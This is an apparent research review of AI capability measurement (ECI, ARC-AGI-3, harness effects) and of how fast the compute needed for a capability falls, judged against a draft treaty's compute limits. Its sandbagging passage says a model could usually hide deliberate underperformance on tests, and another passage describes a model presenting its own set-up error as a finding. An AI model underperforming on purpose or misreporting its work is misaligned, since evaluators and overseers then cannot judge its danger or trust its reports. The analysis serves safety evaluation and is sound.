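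Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models have gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. However, Anthropic explains its threshold in terms of effective compute, and gaining points twice as fast means effective compute is growing twice as fast only if each tenfold increase in it adds the same number of points. The wide interval is a good reason not to treat the threshold as definitely crossed, but its values are too high to support a claim that the threshold is far away.

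A single number also hides differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reworking of Epoch's data, splits general ability into four parts. It finds that models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning by mid-2026, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the ECI even if it is very capable in its field. A dangerous tool for designing toxic molecules could therefore get a low score.

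Epoch publishes a separate index for hacking, which is a better guide to that danger than a measure of general ability. But neither this index nor the time horizon comes with a defined threshold for danger. Setting one requires working out where a dangerous task belongs on the scale, which is hardest for tasks that no model has completed.

### What a score near zero leaves open

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate is probably below 6 per cent. If the task has a slope of 0.2, the model is then at least 14 ECI points short of succeeding half the time, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. If the slope is 0.5, the gap could be as small as 5.5 points, or less than five months. The test sets no upper limit on the gap, and nobody can measure the slope until some models begin to succeed. Epoch allows for this weakness in its field-specific indexes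 by requiring a model to score between 5 and 95 per cent on at least two benchmarks.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a low score can rise. It is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. ARC Prize (2026) still described the games as "hard for today's AI" at the end of June, when the first prize round closed.

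The table shows the scores of OpenAI's models. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the model |
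|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard set-up, Sol scored 7.8 per cent, about 7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5, and Astra then gained 55 points over Sol. On a logistic curve the two advances are almost equal, so it was a mistake to see Sol's as small. If the scores are read as chances of success, the odds rose roughly twentyfold each time, from about 1:250 to 1:12 and then to 1.7:1. This is only an approximation, because the scores measure efficiency.

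Even the test's designers misjudged how far models were from human performance. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could solve. But in the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The best models made similar progress at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. In six months, they went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

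ARC Prize does not regard Astra as an artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal, unlike most of the real world. Dangerous abilities may therefore not all appear as suddenly. Still, these results show that a score near zero cannot by itself justify placing a compute limit well above today's models.

### How much the set-up matters

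The difference between the two columns in the table comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls its inputs, tools and memory. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface. The model has to choose what to write in its visible notes, and the harness does not carry its private reasoning over from one action to the next.

After Sol scored poorly, OpenAI found that the model had to work out each game afresh after every move, and that the test software dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI then turned on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarizes the history when it gets long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent, so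 Sol was much closer to an ordinary person at these games than its first score suggested.

Better elicitation does not always require more inference compute. Astra's best score on the standard harness cost about $26,000, while its 99.9 per cent on the adapted one cost about $19,000. At low reasoning effort on the standard harness, it scored only 17.5 per cent. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the developers of an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reports an even larger effect for Claude Opus 5, which went from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent with the toolkit's harness.

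ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since identical conditions make it easier to compare models from different companies. But someone judging danger needs to know the most a model can do, because an attacker will use the best harness available. If a model was tested with a poor harness, it can do more than its score suggests, and a limit on training compute based on that score will be too high.

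Commercial incentives make the problem worse. OpenAI had strong reason to investigate a low score that made its product look weak. A company has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, since a higher score might oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. Outside testers should therefore get enough time and access to improve the set-up, and when they report a low score, they should explain how hard they tried to raise it.

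A model might also do badly on purpose when it recognises a test. Astra could usually hide deliberate underperformance when OpenAI told it to. A scale like the ECI could help catch this, because the joint fit predicts what a model should score on each benchmark. If a model did well on programming and mathematics but far worse than predicted on hacking, testers would have reason to look more closely, though they would have to rule out innocent explanations such as refusals or training that neglected hacking. The method would not catch a model that underperformed on everything.

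### High scores and real work

Scores can also make a model look more capable than it is. Developers sometimes train for particular benchmarks, and some benchmarks are faulty. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to decide on the other four.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that is closer to real work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

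The errors were often failures of judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. The models did better at programming and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

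Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores. This is strong evidence that scoring highest on a general scale does not make a model a competent employee. However, Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models learn to do, models will keep failing the trial no matter how much of the staff's work they take over.

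The employee standard is also stricter than many kinds of harm require. A flawed attack plan could still save an expert a lot of time, because the expert can find and fix the mistakes. The same 65 per cent might be much less useful to a novice, who could not fix them.

A benchmark that allows one try at each question cannot show how reliably a model would answer the same question repeatedly. Suppose two models each score 97 per cent. The first has an independent 3 per cent chance of error on every try, so it would answer only about 86 per cent of the questions correctly five times in a row. The second always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions, so it would still score 97 per cent if five correct answers in a row were required.

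Consistency matters more for some dangers than for others. An attacker who can easily try again needs only one success, and a model that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Consistent accuracy matters much more to someone making a pathogen, who may lose weeks of work and scarce materials to one bad instruction.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

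In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can check the answer quickly and reliably, for example by running a program against a set of tests. Developers can then reward a model automatically for thousands of correct answers. They cannot easily do this when the task is to choose a research direction, because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

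METR's November update is evidence of a gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also supports a gap and reports early evidence from Epoch that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

There is good evidence that the gap exists, and it may plausibly be growing, but this is unproven. Showing growth would require measuring both kinds of task in the same way at two different times, and METR has only just added its open-ended tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) sees expert-level creativity and judgement in some of Fable 5.2's work, but also finds areas where it falls well behind people. His examples come from one person's use of the model and are weaker evidence than METR's tests, but they make it hard to argue that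 open-ended ability has not improved.

The gap doesn't make models safe, either. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that AI can greatly speed up research while people still supply much of the judgement. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI could cross a threshold based on the pace of progress while a fully automated research team is still far away.

Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to verify, because it is immediately clear whether an attack worked. Training can therefore improve it quickly, so a low score today is little reassurance about next year. Evading a live security team is harder to practise, because defenders adapt and an intruder may not know it has been detected.

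In biology, a computer can grade answers to written questions and some predictions about proteins, but laboratory work takes days or weeks and depends on physical skill. AI may therefore improve more slowly at laboratory work, but testers will also find any improvement harder to notice.

Benchmark scores are most informative about hacking, where models have already become dangerous, and least informative about the overthrow of human control, the catastrophe that the draft treaty's ban aims to prevent. An overthrow would require planning over long periods against people who fight back, and no benchmark comes close to testing that.

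## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

After a model achieves a test result, later developers will need less compute to match it. A compute limit holds back a capability only while developers need more compute than the limit allows. The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed falls threefold each year. Researchers' estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

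### A curve that shifts left

The compute efficiency gain of a better method is the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If the old method needs 10^25 FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^24, the gain is 4. On a graph with training compute along the bottom, in powers of ten, and capability up the side, models that share a method but differ in compute lie roughly on a rising line. The better method's line lies further to the left, and the horizontal distance between the two lines corresponds to the gain.

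The same graph shows that a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with the new method gets a model that would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one. That larger figure, the training compute multiplied by the gain, is the model's effective compute.

Ho uses this picture in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, but warns that it assumes the lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, large training runs gain more than small ones, and no single number describes the gain. The picture also fits distillation badly, because a developer can't use distillation to reach a new level of capability without a stronger teacher model.

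Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe. One developer reaches a certain level, another later reaches it with less compute, and the dates and compute figures give the rate. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires knowing how much compute last year's methods would have needed to produce this year's best model. No company will pay for such a large training run using outdated methods, so researchers extrapolate from small models.

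Catch-up progress, which lowers the compute needed to match an existing model, can be faster than progress at the frontier, since a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. It can also be slower. If extra compute brings less and less improvement at the frontier, matching the gain from a better method there may take an enormous amount of extra compute. Catch-up progress matters most for a compute limit, because the limit fails when someone can reproduce a dangerous model while staying under it.

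Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient over the period, or roughly 3.5× a year.

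The fall was much faster at a fixed, low score. The least compute a major developer used to reach that score fell about fiftyfold, from 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. If small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The first model passed that score in January 2023, so these falls took at most 26 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of at least 6 a year among major developers and at least 60 a year among all developers.

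Mertens and colleagues may attribute too much of the progress at the frontier to compute. They estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the leading models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27. OpenAI has not published the figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. If GPT-4.5 used much less than 4 × 10^27, better methods account for more of the progress than Mertens and colleagues estimate.

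### Fitting an equation to many models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It fits an equation relating how well a model predicts text to its size, its training data and its date, using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a fall of 2.8× a year that is usually rounded to 3×. With updated data, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly rate runs from 1.5× to 64×. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is a better guide to past progress than to the current rate.

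The economist Parker Whitfill objected that the equation treats all developers as having equally good software at any given date. In practice some are well ahead, and the quality of a developer's software is probably correlated with how much compute it uses. If the developers with the best methods also train the biggest models, the equation overstates the effect of compute, because some of the gains came from their methods. It understates the effect of compute if developers with weak methods make up for them by using more. Ho calls this objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

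Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round a related problem, which is that compute and methods have improved together and are hard to separate. They used the scores that became the Epoch Capabilities Index, on an earlier scale, and wrote a model's score S as:

S = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, so that only compute varied. With k known, each model's score and compute give its b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the yearly gain is:

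g = e^(Δb/k)

Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168, which gives about 6×.

The estimated rate depends on k, and Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three model families, all from Meta and with four models each. The first Llama family implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls 5× a year, while Llama 2 implies 4× and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Together, the confidence intervals span 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 is so different. They also assume the gain is the same at every scale, but lacked the data to test this.

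### Tracking the cheapest model at each score

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measured catch-up more directly. Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, took compute estimates from Epoch's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. At each of twelve score levels, Scher found each model that set a new record for low training compute and drew a line through these models. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with more record-setting models showed a 57-fold yearly fall, which Scher rounds to 60.

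The slopes of the individual lines range from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. The steepest line starts with Grok 3. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute, on Epoch's estimate. The line is so steep because Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, not because training methods improved that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the weighted average only to 44× and does not change the median. The median is the safer figure because a few extreme slopes hardly affect it.

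One pair of models makes such rates easier to believe. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B with about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Seven and a half months later, its Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold reduction in training compute, or about 47× a year. Part of the improvement came from long reasoning, as the newer model wrote about seven times as much text to complete the same benchmarks. But the two models also performed very similarly before post-training, when neither had learned to reason at length.

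Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×. They trusted it less than their equation because it had few data points. Scher replies that the method used more models than the twelve used to estimate k. Scher also objects that they left distilled models out of the main estimate, since a real follower could use distillation. That objection seems right when judging a compute limit.

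Allowing for all of this and for post-training, Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. In late November, Epoch AI's page collecting its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, listed no newer overall estimate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
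|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
| Ho | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

These four estimates are not independent. Ho wrote or led three of them, and the last is a judgement based partly on the others, so their agreement that progress is fast is weaker evidence than it seems.

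### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimating the rate from only a few models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for that performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of about 244 million (5^12) in a year.

Many of the most important models are missing because their developers do not publish training compute. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. If o1's training compute were public, the line that begins with Grok 3 would start lower and fall less steeply. Adding a missing recent model trained with little compute to the end of a line would make the line fall more steeply.

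Developers also rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, so most estimates count only pre-training. For a recent model with a lot of post-training, this understates the compute and makes the model look more efficient than it is. Ho reports that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on some math and science benchmarks. Estimates limited to pre-training, like the one from 2024, leave out this gain.

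Developers often train newer models to do well on benchmarks, which also makes gains in efficiency harder to measure. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Llama 2. Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions designed to raise benchmark scores, while Llama 2's was mostly ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests this. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from a change in what developers train for.

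The compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall faster for some skills than for others. Developers train models heavily for programming, which seems to improve their hacking ability too, so the compute needed for hacking may fall as fast as benchmark estimates imply. Developers train models much less for the practical side of laboratory work, so the compute needed for that could fall more slowly. None of the estimates directly measures a dangerous ability.

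Some evidence points to slower progress even on ordinary benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the top of the range of scores at each amount of pre-training compute. It fitted this boundary to earlier models and checked it against later ones. The boundary still held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2 per cent, but kept rising in mathematics. If the compute needed for every skill fell tenfold each year, the boundary should have risen on all six. Scores near a benchmark's ceiling have little room to rise, which may explain part of the result, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that one rate applies to every capability.

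### Methods that help more at larger scale

If efficiency improves 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Yet both are transformers with fairly similar designs. Better data could account for much of the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, that a few old methods have become more valuable as training runs have grown.

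The researchers began by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most changes had little effect. A newer activation function, a small mathematical step inside the network, made training 17 per cent more efficient, and no single change improved efficiency by as much as 4×. The gains also overlapped. Four changes whose separate gains multiply to 3.4× gave only 1.3× together. Even after adding other improvements from the literature, the researchers could explain less than 100× of the 22,000× efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

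They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Their fitted curves, in which L is the loss and 1.9 its assumed floor, show why:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

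LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the other model's as compute grows. At equal loss, the ratio of the other model's compute to the transformer's is proportional to C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4, although its design stays the same.

The gain from replacing Kaplan's balance of model size and data with Chinchilla's also grows with scale, from almost nothing at about 10^20 FLOP to around 10× in frontier runs. Extending these gains to the 2025 frontier, which Gundlach and colleagues place at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, gives a total gain over an LSTM of 21,400×. The transformer contributes 846× and the Chinchilla correction nearly 10×, which together make up 91 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

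*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, illustrates how this can mislead. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers had switched to the transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards, the usual method would still show a further tenfold improvement over those seven years, entirely because models had become larger.

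The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measure the efficiency of a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active at a time, as in DeepSeek-V3. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a research group's commentary from August 2026, points out that other experiments found larger gains from mixture-of-experts, 7× in one and 20× in another, and that these gains also grew with compute. That would strengthen the case that scale matters, but it would also mean the 2× figure is too low.

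### Progress in smaller training runs

If the biggest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs, a developer limited to small runs has benefited much less than the yearly averages suggest. Forethought calculates from Gundlach's figures that between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400×, or about 3.5× a year, at the frontier, where runs kept getting larger. For runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it improved 155×, or 1.9× a year, and almost all of that came from the switch to transformers.

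Controlled experiments also find slow progress at this scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given capability by 12.0× over the six years, and newer recipes reduced it by 3.7×. Together they reduced it by only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. That is about a third of the 44× the two gains would give if they multiplied.

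A real project suggests a similar rate. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 6 in that 600-fold saving, and running the same operations more efficiently for a factor of about 2.5. The remaining factor of 40 comes from using fewer operations, a reduction of about 1.7× a year.

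But none of this proves that progress is slow at the scale of the proposed limits. The treaty's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment and above the level that Gundlach and colleagues call the frontier of 2025. A developer training just below that limit already gets nearly all the benefit of transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The limit would remove only the extra advantage of methods that become fully effective at 10^25 FLOP or more.

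There is also direct evidence of fast progress below the limit. The fiftyfold fall that Mertens and colleagues found among major developers occurred between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, and Qwen3-30B-A3B used less than 10^24. These models had advantages that the small experiments lacked, including artificial training data and, in many cases, stronger models to learn from. Patel and Han used only public text, mostly selected from the same crawl of the web, and tested their models on fairly easy questions. Their result shows how slowly the published basics of pre-training improved, but it is weak evidence about the progress available to a developer with a good teacher model and a large budget for data.

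Small experiments may also understate the gains from methods that keep very large runs stable or handle long texts, because small runs don't benefit from them. They may overstate the gains from data filtering, because a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Patel and Han think their data gains might shrink at larger scales for this reason.

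Gundlach and colleagues used training runs of between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTMs below 10^17, and extrapolated the results to 10^23, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. In a revised analysis they estimated a total gain of 3,360× by 2023. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25 per cent, while holding the curves to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, gave estimates from 485× to 35,860×. They relied on the literature for the effect of better data instead of testing it, and left out post-training, where much of the recent progress has come from. The experiments are good evidence that the gain from transformers grows with scale, but weak evidence about how large it is in a frontier run.

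Developers might also respond to a limit by changing what they work on. Researchers at leading companies have mostly looked for methods that improve the largest runs, because those were the runs they planned. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on compute they might learn to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress at small scale would then be a poor guide to future progress, since few well-funded teams were trying. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would hold better than a 3× yearly fall in the compute needed implies. That is plausible for pre-training methods, but much less so for better data or learning from stronger models.

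### How long a capability takes to fall below a limit

Rearranging the formula for a lasting limit, L = C / g^t, gives the time a capability takes to come within a given limit. With T for the limit, C for the compute that first produced the capability and g for the yearly fall:

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

If a hypothetical frontier model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the compute needed for the same capability would have to fall 500-fold to reach the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP. If it fell threefold each year, this would take ln(500) / ln(3) = 6.21 / 1.10, or about 5.7 years. The table gives the time in years for three limits.

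| Limit (FLOP) | 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU scrutiny) | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 (treaty ban) | 9.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 (treaty monitoring) | 15.6 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

The last row matters because the treaty would not require permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Barnett warns that if the compute needed kept falling until one consumer graphics chip was enough to train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

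Uncertainty about g matters far more than uncertainty about C. If the model used 10^27 FLOP, twice the assumed figure, the estimate at g = 10× per year rises from 2.7 years to 3.0. With C at the assumed figure, moving g across Ho's 80 per cent interval, from 2× to 50× per year, changes the estimate from 9.0 years to 1.6.

The formula also assumes that g is the same at every scale. If gains are smaller for smaller runs, the compute needed falls more slowly as it approaches the limit. In a hypothetical case where the rate declines steadily from 10× a year at 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 2× a year at 10^24, the compute needed takes about 4.6 years to reach the limit, instead of 2.7 at a constant 10×. A small model can also store only so much knowledge, so for some abilities the compute needed could stop falling before it reaches the limit.

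C must also be the least compute anyone could have used. If the first developer used more than it needed, as xAI apparently did with Grok 3, the calculation starts from too high a figure, and others may match the model within weeks. T must cover the same kinds of compute as C. A model that reaches the old score with less training but much longer reasoning has shifted some of the compute to inference, which a training limit does not cover.

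Finally, g has to stay constant over time. A successful ban on research would lower it, and so might an end to the growth in compute, since larger runs have made some methods easier to discover. AI that does research could raise it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with no additional compute or researchers. It does so in 49 per cent of simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest, so whether g stays constant may depend on how high it already is. But the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute needed for experiments and training, which a cap on the size of training runs would restrict. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore probably less likely under a cap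 than the simulations suggest.

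## Why models with the same training compute differ in capability

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba released Qwen3-235B, two open-weight models trained with almost the same amount of compute (about 4.1 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively). Scout scores 131 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Qwen3 scores 140, a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The developers had made different choices about data, design and post-training, but a compute limit would have treated the two models the same.

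### Estimates for individual models

Those figures come from a dataset that Epoch AI published in May 2026. It lists ECI scores, estimates of training compute, and Epoch's level of confidence in each compute estimate. The scores predate Epoch's November revision of the index, which may have changed some of them slightly.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
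| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | 140 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
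| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | – | 158 |

Epoch has no training compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models when it published the data. GPT-5 is the latest OpenAI model with an estimate, and that estimate is speculative.

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. xAI did not publish the number, so Epoch estimated it from what is known about Grok 3 and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. Epoch estimated that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, that many chip-hours would give 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate implies that the chips achieved about 57 per cent of their peak, which is high but possible.

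Some developer has probably used more training compute than Grok 4 since. A SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Grok 5 was in training in May 2026 at Colossus II, a data centre with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Using all of it for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak would give 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, although SpaceX also rents out part of its capacity. Extending the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute from Grok 4 to December 2026 gives nearly the same figure. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, expected in late 2025 that nobody would do a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The largest run of 2026 could plausibly be anywhere between 10^27 and 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

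Some entries in Epoch's database also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch may estimate a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. Those models will appear to fit the trend between compute and capability because Epoch used that trend to estimate their compute.

Epoch's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is about a tenth of what the study by Mertens and colleagues implies. If Epoch is right, training compute grew about 470-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and better methods explain more of the gain in capability than Mertens and colleagues concluded.

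### Post-training

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about a sixth of the compute it had used for GPT-4.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 scores 12 points higher. The compute figure for GPT-5 would have to be almost six times too low for GPT-5 to have used more than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the result to post-training.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With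 the new techniques, a developer could match its performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, which reduces the total from $202 million to $22 million.

Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies between benchmarks. The estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A later developer who learns from published methods can skip many of those experiments, so the compute used in the final run may be a fair guide to how much that developer needs.

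DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it built R1 on the same base model as V3. R1's extra training raised training compute by about 6 per cent and the ECI score by seven points. An update to R1 in May 2025 brought total training compute to 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the score to 142. These gains came from post-training and from R1's longer reasoning when it answers, which uses more inference compute.

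OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as GPT-5 and got a better model. According to Epoch, it didn't because it lacked the time. Reasoning training requires a lot of experiments and specially made data, and a larger model takes longer to run through each practice task. Competitors were ahead in programming, so OpenAI did as much as it could with a smaller model.

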